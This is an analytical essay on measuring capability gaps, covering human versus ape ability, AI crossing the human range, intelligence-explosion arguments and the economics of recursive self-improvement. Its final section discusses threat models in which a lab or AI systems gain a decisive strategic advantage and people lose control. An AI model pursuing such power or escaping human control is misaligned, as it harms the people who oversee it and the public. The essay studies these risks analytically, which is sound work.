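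The percentage of DNA that differs between humans and chimpanzees also depends on what geneticists count. *MUMmer4*, a paper about software for comparing genomes, found a difference of 1.93 percent, compared with 1.23 percent in the original 2005 chimpanzee genome paper. The newer comparison matched more DNA and may have counted more small insertions and deletions, but it still left out about a tenth of the human sequence. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, note that researchers have traditionally excluded the most repetitive and fastest-changing regions.

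A small change in DNA can have a small or a large effect on ability, so even if small genetic differences account for our lead over chimpanzees, that doesn't support Tyson's suggestion that the lead may not be so vast.

The argument is harder to dismiss without percentages. Evolution turned the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees into humans in about six million years, without redesigning the brain from scratch. Humans ended up with overwhelming power over their relatives. A similarly modest change beyond the human level might have similar consequences. This assumes that another such change is possible, and that humans' power came from the ability of individual brains.

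### Close in which unit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, drew a picture that supports this version. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a long line, with the last two almost touching. He placed imaginary minds, such as a computer the size of a planet, far to the right. He argued that Einstein's brain and the village idiot's are similar in design because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A reader replied that mice have these parts too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the picture at a conference in 2006, thought Einstein belonged far to the right.

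They could not settle the disagreement without a unit. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander tried using the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, as the unit. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger by subtraction (5 against 2), but the gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger by division (a factor of 5 against a factor of 3).

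In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says the line could measure either performance on tasks people care about or the effort needed to build a machine that performs at that level. Two minds can be far apart in performance even if turning one into the other takes little work.

People seem to differ a great deal in performance. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. AI Impacts cautions that such differences may come from training or personality rather than general ability.

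A later forum debate showed how much the size of a gap depends on the unit. One participant claimed that the gap between the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and a median player is 10 to 1,000 times as large as the gap between a median player and a very weak one. Another put the three at Elo ratings of about 2,850, 1,000 and 0. In rating points, the upper gap is then 1.85 times as large as the lower one. In odds of winning, it is 133 times as large, a factor of about 42,000 against about 316. But odds multiply along a chain of players, and two gaps of the smaller size would come to 2,000 rating points, more than the 1,850 points of the upper gap. Rating points are therefore the better unit for a picture that puts gaps side by side.

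Another participant recalled that in 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler had looked at abilities with a true zero, including physical ones such as running. The best person in a thousand often had only two to three times as much of the ability as the worst. Differences in output can still be much larger. If the number of papers someone publishes is proportional to the product of their ideas, intelligence and hard work, and each varies by a factor of 2.5, someone at the top in all three will publish about 16 times as much as someone at the bottom in all three.

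Some of the evidence for a wide range of human ability was circular. Most people could not have invented general relativity, but it is used as an example of genius because almost nobody could have. On tasks chosen this way, the range would look just as wide even if all human abilities were nearly equal.

Comparing how fast humans and animals learn avoids this problem. One participant found an experiment, apparently from the 1960s, on learning to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best group of humans 138. Children needed 550 fewer trials than chimpanzees, and the best humans needed 622 fewer than the children. These differences are similar, but the ratios are very different, since the children learned 1.7 times as fast as the chimpanzees and the best humans 5.5 times as fast as the children. This is one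 old experiment, and young children are a poor substitute for the least able adults.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts gauged the effort by estimating how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of a top or well-trained human.

| Task | Beginner level | Top or trained human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
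| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Classifying photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Several of the dates are rough. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the starting date comes from an unsourced graph. The end date is firmer, since a program reached a rating of 2,902 in 2006, above Garry Kasparov's 2,851. For draughts, the starting date could be as late as 1961, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses about the early programs. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, could show only that a program had beaten one strong professional, not that it was better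 than every human.

Photo labelling is the weakest comparison. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained level on a test of five people, whose median accuracy was 81 percent, and its trained level on one person who had practised the categories and got 5.1 percent wrong. Few people ever practise this task, so a real champion might do much better.

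These figures count against the idea that a machine at the level of a weak human will overtake the best humans almost at once. But years are an imperfect measure of effort, because the number of researchers, the money they spend and the speed of their computers change over time. The 49 years of work on chess may have involved less effort than three years of work on something else.

### Why the crossing took so long

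Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggested that differences between people come partly from harmful mutations, which appear in every generation. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, even if the machine was hard to design and nobody knows how to improve it. The differences between people would then be little evidence of how hard it is to build something more intelligent than people. Alexander found this explanation incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the gap between an average person and Einstein should be anywhere near as large as the gap between a mouse and an average person.

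Alexander considered whether human brains are badly suited to chess. He imagined a child with an expensive gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She can build a calculator out of blocks, but it will be extremely slow. If most people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, early programs could match them despite being far simpler than a brain. This explanation doesn't fit driving, which relies on skills our brains evolved for, such as recognising objects and moving around them. In 2017 self-driving cars still seemed to Alexander to be stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.

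Machines may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their overall performance falls in the human range. Alexander accepted this but was surprised that the average was so often near the human level. One of his readers answered that people hold contests only where both sides have a chance, and so nobody pits a person against a computer at adding up spreadsheets.

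The remaining possibility is that the human range is enormous. Alexander imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that started at zero and improved steadily would spend three-quarters of its time getting from the village idiot to Einstein. Alexander also drew a less comforting conclusion, that if evolution got from chimpanzees to Einstein so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

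### Language models since 2023

Language models have crossed the human range quickly on some tasks and have hardly entered it on others. In 2023 GPT-4 fell well short of a well-educated adult in mathematics on the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues, but by July 2026 several AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI therefore went from below an educated adult to the top of the hardest school competition in little more than three years, which is much closer to the time it took with photographs than to the time it took with chess. It had not yet crossed the whole human range, because research mathematics goes well beyond the Olympiad.

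Progress on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games was even faster. GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as its predecessor when both models ran with the same surrounding software, and with better-suited software it needed fewer actions than the human baseline. But GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories, and in August 2026 the best models were still worse than human experts at another kind of abstract puzzle.

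Because of this unevenness, machines can take a long time to cross the human range for a whole job, even if they cross it quickly in each skill. Suppose a job needs two skills, and machines cross the human range in one between 2020 and 2023 and in the other between 2030 and 2033. Each crossing takes three years, but the machines take 13 years to go from below the human range in both skills to above it in both.

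In 2023 a forum user tested Yudkowsky's picture by treating GPT-2 as roughly a chimpanzee and GPT-4 as better than the village idiot. On that reading, a model at Einstein's level should have followed within about a year, and none did. Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was staying near the human level for longer than he had pictured. The test is loose, since neither model resembles a chimpanzee or a person in every ability. Another user suggested that models stay near the human level because they learn from human writing, whereas chess programs can generate their own practice games.

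A gap that AI crosses in a few years can still be large when measured in other units, such as compute. If effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, as Ryan Greenblatt estimates, it grows more than 3,000-fold in three years. AI may therefore have moved quickly from the level of ordinary people towards that of the best because developers are adding resources so fast, rather than because the two levels are close together.

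### Language and accumulated culture

Humans may owe their power over other apes less to individual ability than to language and culture, which let each generation build on what earlier ones learned. No single person could invent agriculture, metalworking and antibiotics from nothing. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises a study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave apes and young children the same tests. Chimpanzees and children aged two and a half did about equally well on problems about the physical world, but the children did much better on social ones. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, apes that watch someone use a tool seem to attend mainly to the result, while children also copy the actions.

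Better copying can greatly increase how many techniques a group knows, even if its members become no more inventive. Suppose a group invents ten techniques in each generation and passes on a fixed share of what it already knows. If it passes on half, its stock levels off at 20 techniques. If it passes on 95 percent, the stock levels off at 200, and at 99 percent it reaches 1,000. The last improvement raises the share by only about 4 percent but eventually gives the group five times as many techniques.

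The tests with apes and children are not decisive, because human children go on to learn things that no ape ever has. Tyson notes that primatologists will never get a chimpanzee to do long division. Access to human culture is therefore not enough, because a brain also has to be able to absorb it. The tests may not capture that ability well. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that monkeys did about as well as apes. *The lemur baseline* found no significant difference on the social tasks between seven species, from mouse lemurs to chimpanzees.

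Individual ability and culture also reinforce each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orang-utans in zoos. In the wild, Sumatran orang-utans are more sociable. The Sumatrans in zoos were better at solving problems, which fits the hypothesis that animals that evolve to learn from others also become better at working things out alone.

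### An AI slightly above the best humans

If individual ability explains human power and the human range is narrow, the kind of progress that took an AI from the level of an average person to Einstein's would soon take it far beyond him. If the range is wide, an AI slightly above the best humans would be more like a somewhat better Einstein, and people would probably have longer to respond before its lead became large. Einstein was far better at physics than other people but had no control over them, and neither view implies that such an AI would have the advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees.

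If culture explains human power, a slight lead in individual ability matters even less. Chimpanzees cannot read our books, but people and AI systems draw on the same written knowledge. People can also often learn from what an AI discovers. Starting to accumulate knowledge through language may have been a step that a species takes only once, in which case extra intelligence would not bring a second jump of the same size.

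But AI systems could be much better than people at passing on knowledge, which is what made culture powerful. A student takes years to learn part of what a teacher knows, whereas a developer can copy an entire trained model almost immediately and without loss. Developers get only part of this benefit today, because what one copy learns while working reaches the others only through shared notes or further training. If developers remove that limit, the cultural explanation predicts a large advantage for AI. That advantage would come from copying and sharing, so even an AI slightly less capable than the best humans could have it.

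## Percentage gains in the argument that AI will improve itself rapidly

AI systems could also become much more capable than people by designing better AI systems, which would then design even better ones. Most versions of this argument assume that each generation improves on the last by some percentage. Whether the improvements amount to an explosion depends on what the percentage measures.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

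In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

The argument includes no estimate of how much better each machine would be. If the machines' speeds were 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each machine would be faster than the last, but none would be twice as fast as the first.

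The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument a more precise form. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
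2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise relies on the fact that developers can usually improve a method such as machine learning after it first works.

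The third premise contains Good's explosion. Chalmers uses δ (delta) for the amount by which the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator. If every system can create a successor that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough steps will lead to AI++. This requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

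### Ten percent at a time

If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence doubles by the eighth round and passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th. Chalmers also considers gains that halve each round, from 10 percent to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence then levels off about 21 percent above where it started.

Chalmers also combines the argument with one about speed. Suppose each machine needs two years, as it experiences time, to create a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. The first round takes two years of ordinary time, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many rounds fit into four years. He accepts that physics would eventually stop this. Most of the growth is in speed, since after ten rounds the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

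Speed has a true zero, so "1,024 times as fast" has a clear meaning, but "2.6 times as intelligent" has a clear meaning only if intelligence has a ratio scale. The table shows how the 10 percent series changes when we score the same machines on different scales. S is the original score, and the other two columns rank the machines in the same order.

| Round | S | log₂ S | 1 − 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|
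| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 4.59 | 2.20 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 9.85 | 3.30 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 21.11 | 4.40 | 0.95 |

In the S column, the score grows by 114 percent every eight rounds. On the logarithmic scale, it grows by equal steps, so the percentage gain falls from 100 percent to 50 and then 33. In the last column, the score levels off below 1. Rescaling can also make slow growth look explosive. For example, if we raise 2 to the power of each score, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 2, 4, 8, 16. So we can't tell whether intelligence is exploding just from knowing that each machine is more intelligent than the last.

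Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough, but those intuitions leave a lot open. For example, he defines AI++ as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. On Scott Alexander's imaginary scale, a mouse scores 10 and Einstein 200. A machine as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a mouse would score 390 if we measure the gap as a difference and 4,000 if we measure it as a ratio. Starting from Einstein's score, it takes about seven successive gains of 10 percent to reach 390 and 32 to reach 4,000.

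Rescaling can't change whether or when the series reaches a particular machine. If the 20th machine can do a year of a laboratory's research in a day, it can do so whatever score we give it. People who expect an explosion can therefore avoid the problem by describing the end point as a research speed, which has its own unit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does roughly this when it claims that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, that is a twentyfold increase in speed.

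### An explosion "without intelligence"

Chalmers also offers a version for people who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It uses two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, so systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is something people care about, and a large enough increase in G always produces more of it. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, both G and H will explode.

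In the formal version, G(x) is a system's score and G′(x) is the highest score among the systems it can create. The proportionality thesis then says that whenever system a scores higher than system b,

G′(a) ÷ G′(b) ≥ G(a) ÷ G(b)

Suppose people score 8 and can create a machine that scores 16. That machine can then create one that scores at least 32.

This version doesn't require general intelligence, but it still depends on ratios. Chalmers requires only that the scores put systems in the right order, though he mentions that one might require more. If we replace 8, 16 and 32 with their base-2 logarithms, the scores become 3, 4 and 5. The first machine's score is now a third higher than ours, but the best machine it can create scores only a quarter higher than the best we can create, so the condition fails even though the machines haven't changed.

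The condition can also hold when the machines improve little. If we score the machines from earlier, whose speeds are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then each machine creates one with twice its own score. G grows without limit, but speed never reaches twice its starting value.

The link to H rules out this trick, because Chalmers requires that with enough G, H will pass any level we name, and these machines never reach a speed of 2. So his version works if H has a unit of its own, such as the number of research problems a system solves in a day. But someone then has to show that this capacity will keep rising, which Chalmers agrees is a substantive question. He finds a continued rise more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

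### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve its own hardware and algorithms. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduces it with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Such a reaction grows exponentially if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1.

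In the Chicago reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A k of 0.9994 would have been only 0.12 percent lower, but after a thousand generations, a thousand neutrons would have become about 550 instead of about 1,820. The length of a generation also affects the speed of growth. The reaction was slow because it depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that are released late. Without that delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

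Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If the return on work is its natural logarithm, an AI that invests a million units of work in itself gets back 13.8, and reinvesting those adds about 0.00001.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI speeds up the world economy gradually, as earlier inventions did, because no single system contributes more than a small part of all progress.
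- **Explosion (k well above 1).** An AI improves itself quickly by rewriting its software or getting more hardware, without waiting for new factories.

In support of an intelligence explosion, he argues that human evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each substantial gain in cognitive performance. He adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could.

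Yudkowsky does not offer the reactor as evidence about AI. Unlike the uranium in a reactor, an AI might find a way around whatever limits its growth. Neutrons can also be counted, so k doesn't depend on a choice of scale, whereas "equal gains in performance" and "substantial gains in cognitive performance" do. The arguments for the fizzle and the explosion therefore both need a unit, which his summary of them doesn't supply.

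### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level, but he objects to the growth rates. Even exponential growth can be slow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. At 10 percent per round of improvement, it would take 73 rounds, which is 73 years if each round takes a year and about 17 months if each takes a week.

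Thorstad thinks Chalmers has little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers says that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Using it also confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that the difference in design ability was small. Chalmers can answer that the thesis needs to hold only for a limited number of rounds, but one early success is still weak evidence for 49 rounds of 10 percent gains.

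Thorstad also gives five general reasons for doubt, one of which is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He counts sustained growth over several orders of magnitude as extraordinary. This reason is weaker against more modest claims, such as a tenfold increase in research speed.

A second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs being approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad says using AI researchers wouldn't help, because the problems are harder no matter who works on them. That is a good reply to the claim that AI would escape diminishing returns. But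 semiconductors also show that progress can keep its pace if research effort grows fast enough, and AI might supply that effort.

Bottlenecks and physical limits are two more reasons. One slow component can hold back a whole algorithm, just as slow approvals can hold back a project. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build. Chalmers replies to such worries that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

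Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites research that found that exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. At least for chess and Go, this result depends on the scale, because linear growth in Elo ratings is exponential growth in Bradley–Terry strength.

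Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. But the logarithm of the time horizon is at least as natural a measure of capability, so this doesn't settle whether intelligence has grown exponentially either. Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks his opponents for a unit of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

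### Measuring the feedback loop

Economists have since found a way to ask Yudkowsky's question that doesn't require a unit of intelligence. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. They point out that Good's intelligence explosion may not follow even if machines can do all AI research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may increase faster than the machines improve.

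In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product of three effects is greater than 1:

- **Research effort on algorithms.** They estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- **Algorithms on capability.** Algorithms that are 1 percent more efficient add about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
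- **Capability on research effort.** This is the effect of one more index point on the total amount of effective research, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

The first two estimates imply that the threshold for the third effect is about 15 percent per index point. If one extra point raises research effort by 15 percent, algorithms become about 15 percent more efficient, which adds roughly one more point (15 × 0.065 ≈ 1).

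To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave researchers no clear benefit. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, whereas 15 percent a point would have made them about nine times as productive. On these figures, each point eventually leads to about 0.6 of another, so the metaphorical k is about 0.6 and the loop isn't self-sustaining. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each point is growing.

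The result doesn't depend on the scale of the index. If Epoch AI doubled every score, each point would raise research effort by about half as much, but better algorithms would add twice as many points, so the product would stay the same. The two effects also cancel under other smooth rescalings, including logarithms, because the loop starts and ends with algorithmic efficiency, which is a ratio of computing power. Claims about capability itself, such as whether index points accumulate faster each year, depend partly on how the index spaces its scores.

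The estimates are uncertain. In one estimate from the paper's survey, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, below the 9 percent estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

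A self-sustaining loop might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could keep getting better at making algorithms more efficient, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at other work. Chalmers's H leaves this possibility open. The loop could also produce a temporary spurt, which ends when progress depends on parts of the research that AI can't speed up.

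### Twice as fast

Anthropic uses a simpler criterion, a sustained doubling of the speed of AI progress that it can attribute to AI. "Twice as fast" passes the test for a meaningful percentage, but applying the criterion requires measuring progress and estimating how fast it would have been without AI.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview measures acceleration with a slope ratio, which compares the recent rate of increase on the company's own version of the Epoch index with the earlier rate. According to a passage from the card quoted by the forum user andsoitis, the trend had bent upwards, but the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method. Anthropic attributed the bend to specific advances that its human researchers had made without meaningful help from AI.

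A slope ratio depends on the scale. Suppose the best model gains 10 index points in one year and 10 in the next, so the slope ratio is 1. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, it might go from one hour to four and then to 16. That is a gain of three hours in the first year and 12 in the second, so the slope ratio is 4 for the same two years.

In the latest finding, from August 2026, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that the company adopted. If we take research speed as a measure of research effort, a gain of less than twofold over the same 16 points is less than 4.5 percent per point, which is well below the 15 percent threshold and also below the 7 percent one.

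Outsiders can only partly check such findings. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration in an unpublished document. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company has since reworded its threshold for automated AI research to make it more detailed. He expects Anthropic to change a threshold again if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

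If each index point raises research productivity by 9 percent, a laboratory's productivity would double after eight points, but the feedback loop would still be too weak to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power.

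## Capability gaps in arguments about takeover and control

People who fear that AI will lead to a seizure of power may have either of two gaps in mind. One laboratory or country could get so far ahead of its rivals that it could dominate them, or AI systems could get so far ahead of people that nobody could control them. Either gap can be large while the other is small. If every laboratory had the same superhuman system, all the systems would be ahead of people but no laboratory would be ahead of the others. A laboratory with a useful assistant would have a large lead over rivals that had nothing, even if the assistant were still much less capable than people.

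### A lead long enough for domination

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The definition refers to a result, so it doesn't specify how many months or index points are enough. The holder may also decide not to use the advantage, or may try and fail.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate how long a lead would have to be. He was answering people who expect many projects to share in gradual AI progress, so that the leader's rivals are always close behind and can unite against it. For the sake of argument, he accepted a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that one project could still get far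 enough ahead:

1. On several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier.
2. If progress is 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years is worth as much as a lead of 30 years was then. If it is 100 times as fast, 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) is enough.
3. Technology projects often have leads of this length, and a project that keeps its discoveries secret could maintain one for a few years.

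He put the chance that a single project or AI system would gain the ability to dominate at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, supports the first step with examples such as the iron-hulled steamships that made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. However, governing every continent is harder than sinking every fleet. He also guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had an Elo rating about 400 points above that of the entire world in 1910. The two never fought, so nobody can check this rating, and the 400 points only restate his belief that Germany would have had about a 90 percent chance of winning.

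For the third step, he argues that leaks would not speed up as much as research, because spies and institutions would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

Critics object that a project could pull ahead of the world only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo replies that it only has to keep more discoveries secret than any single rival does. Suppose 1,000 discoveries are public, the leader has 100 secret ones, and ten rivals have 60 different secret ones each. The rivals have 600 secrets in total, but each can use only 1,060 discoveries, compared with the leader's 1,100. If the rivals pooled their secrets, they would have 1,600 discoveries and overtake the leader. Kokotajlo expects such coalitions to be difficult, because AI research depends on a few talented people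 talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might dominate.

### Why faster progress shortens the lead

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a mistake in the third step, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret discoveries with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 300 discoveries that its follower lacks, and the follower makes 100 a year, the lead is three years. The same 300 discoveries represent less time when progress speeds up, as does a fixed gap in index points.

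The table shows what happens to this lead if the leader's secret advantage stays the same size:

| Speed of progress | Lead needed for domination | Lead from the same 300 discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| As in the Industrial Revolution | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10 times as fast | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 100 times as fast | 0.3 years | 0.03 years (11 days) |

In every row, the leader has a tenth of the lead it needs for domination, so faster progress alone doesn't bring it closer, and it would need ten times as many secrets.

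A lead doesn't always shrink this way. If each project relies only on its own discoveries, and those discoveries speed up its research, the projects are like two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that perhaps 90 percent of the leader's new ideas would come from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader then gains a little distance but loses most of its three-second lead.

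He concluded that the corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite of his original view. The more widely progress is shared, the harder it is for one project to gain a decisive advantage. He still believed that a 30-year lead would have been enough for such an advantage after the Industrial Revolution, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. He also thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He imagined the company taking over a government through lobbying, activism and intrigue rather than fighting one.

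Kokotajlo's argument depends on the size of the lead, so a ranking of laboratories isn't enough to assess it. Most estimates put open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind closed ones, which is within his range of 0.3 to 3 years. But this is a lag in AI capability, whereas his historical comparison is about military and economic power. A few months' lead in AI would amount to a lead of decades in weapons and industry only if AI had already made progress in those fields many times faster.

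### When an economic lead grows

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a temporary lead in AI turns into lasting economic dominance. A blog post with the same title points out that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded as others imitated them. It adds that a country can catch up in AI capability without catching up economically.

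Sytsma models a leading economy and a following one. The simplest version has two gaps, one in the quality of their AI technology (T) and one in how widely they use it (D). Both are logarithms of ratios:

yearly change in T = a × T + β × D

yearly change in D = ρ × T + d × D

- a and d are negative if the gaps would close by themselves, for example because the follower copies the leader.
- β (beta) is how much wider use improves the technology, for example by producing data to learn from.
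- ρ (rho) is how much better technology increases use.

Even if a and d are both negative, the gaps grow if β × ρ is larger than a × d. Suppose a and d are both −0.2, and the leader starts with 50 percent more income than the follower, with T and D each accounting for half of that lead on the logarithmic scale. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the leader has more than five times the follower's income after 14 years. If they are both 0.1, its lead shrinks to roughly 10 percent over the same period.

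In this model, a lead of any size grows if the feedback is strong. The initial size affects only how soon the gap becomes large. With β and ρ at 0.3, a starting lead of 5 percent also grows, though only to about 22 percent in 14 years.

The full model adds hardware and other capital. A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but a rich leader can outspend its rival on new hardware, so the shortage may protect its position.

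Because nobody knows the strength of these effects, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. Here are the results for the half in which investment responds quickly to new opportunities:

| Leader's head start | Gap tends to close | Gap tends to grow, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
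| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the range of values Sytsma chose for *a*. Sytsma drew evenly from a range in which more than 60 percent of values make a technology lead reinforce itself, as in a self-improvement loop, and about 96 percent of the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap had such a value. The comparison between rows is more informative. A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but barely changes how often the gap closes. A gap can also grow but stay small, since the simulations that stayed below 100-fold ended with an average lead of only about 30 percent.

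What a follower can do about the growth also depends on its cause. Sytsma tested broad restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, imposed once the leader had five times the follower's income. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 6 percent of the cases with self-reinforcing technology and in about 68 percent of the others.

The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, and it leaves out alliances and the possibility that people lose control of AI. Sytsma stresses that economic dominance doesn't mean the leader can compel others by force. An income gap therefore isn't by itself a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

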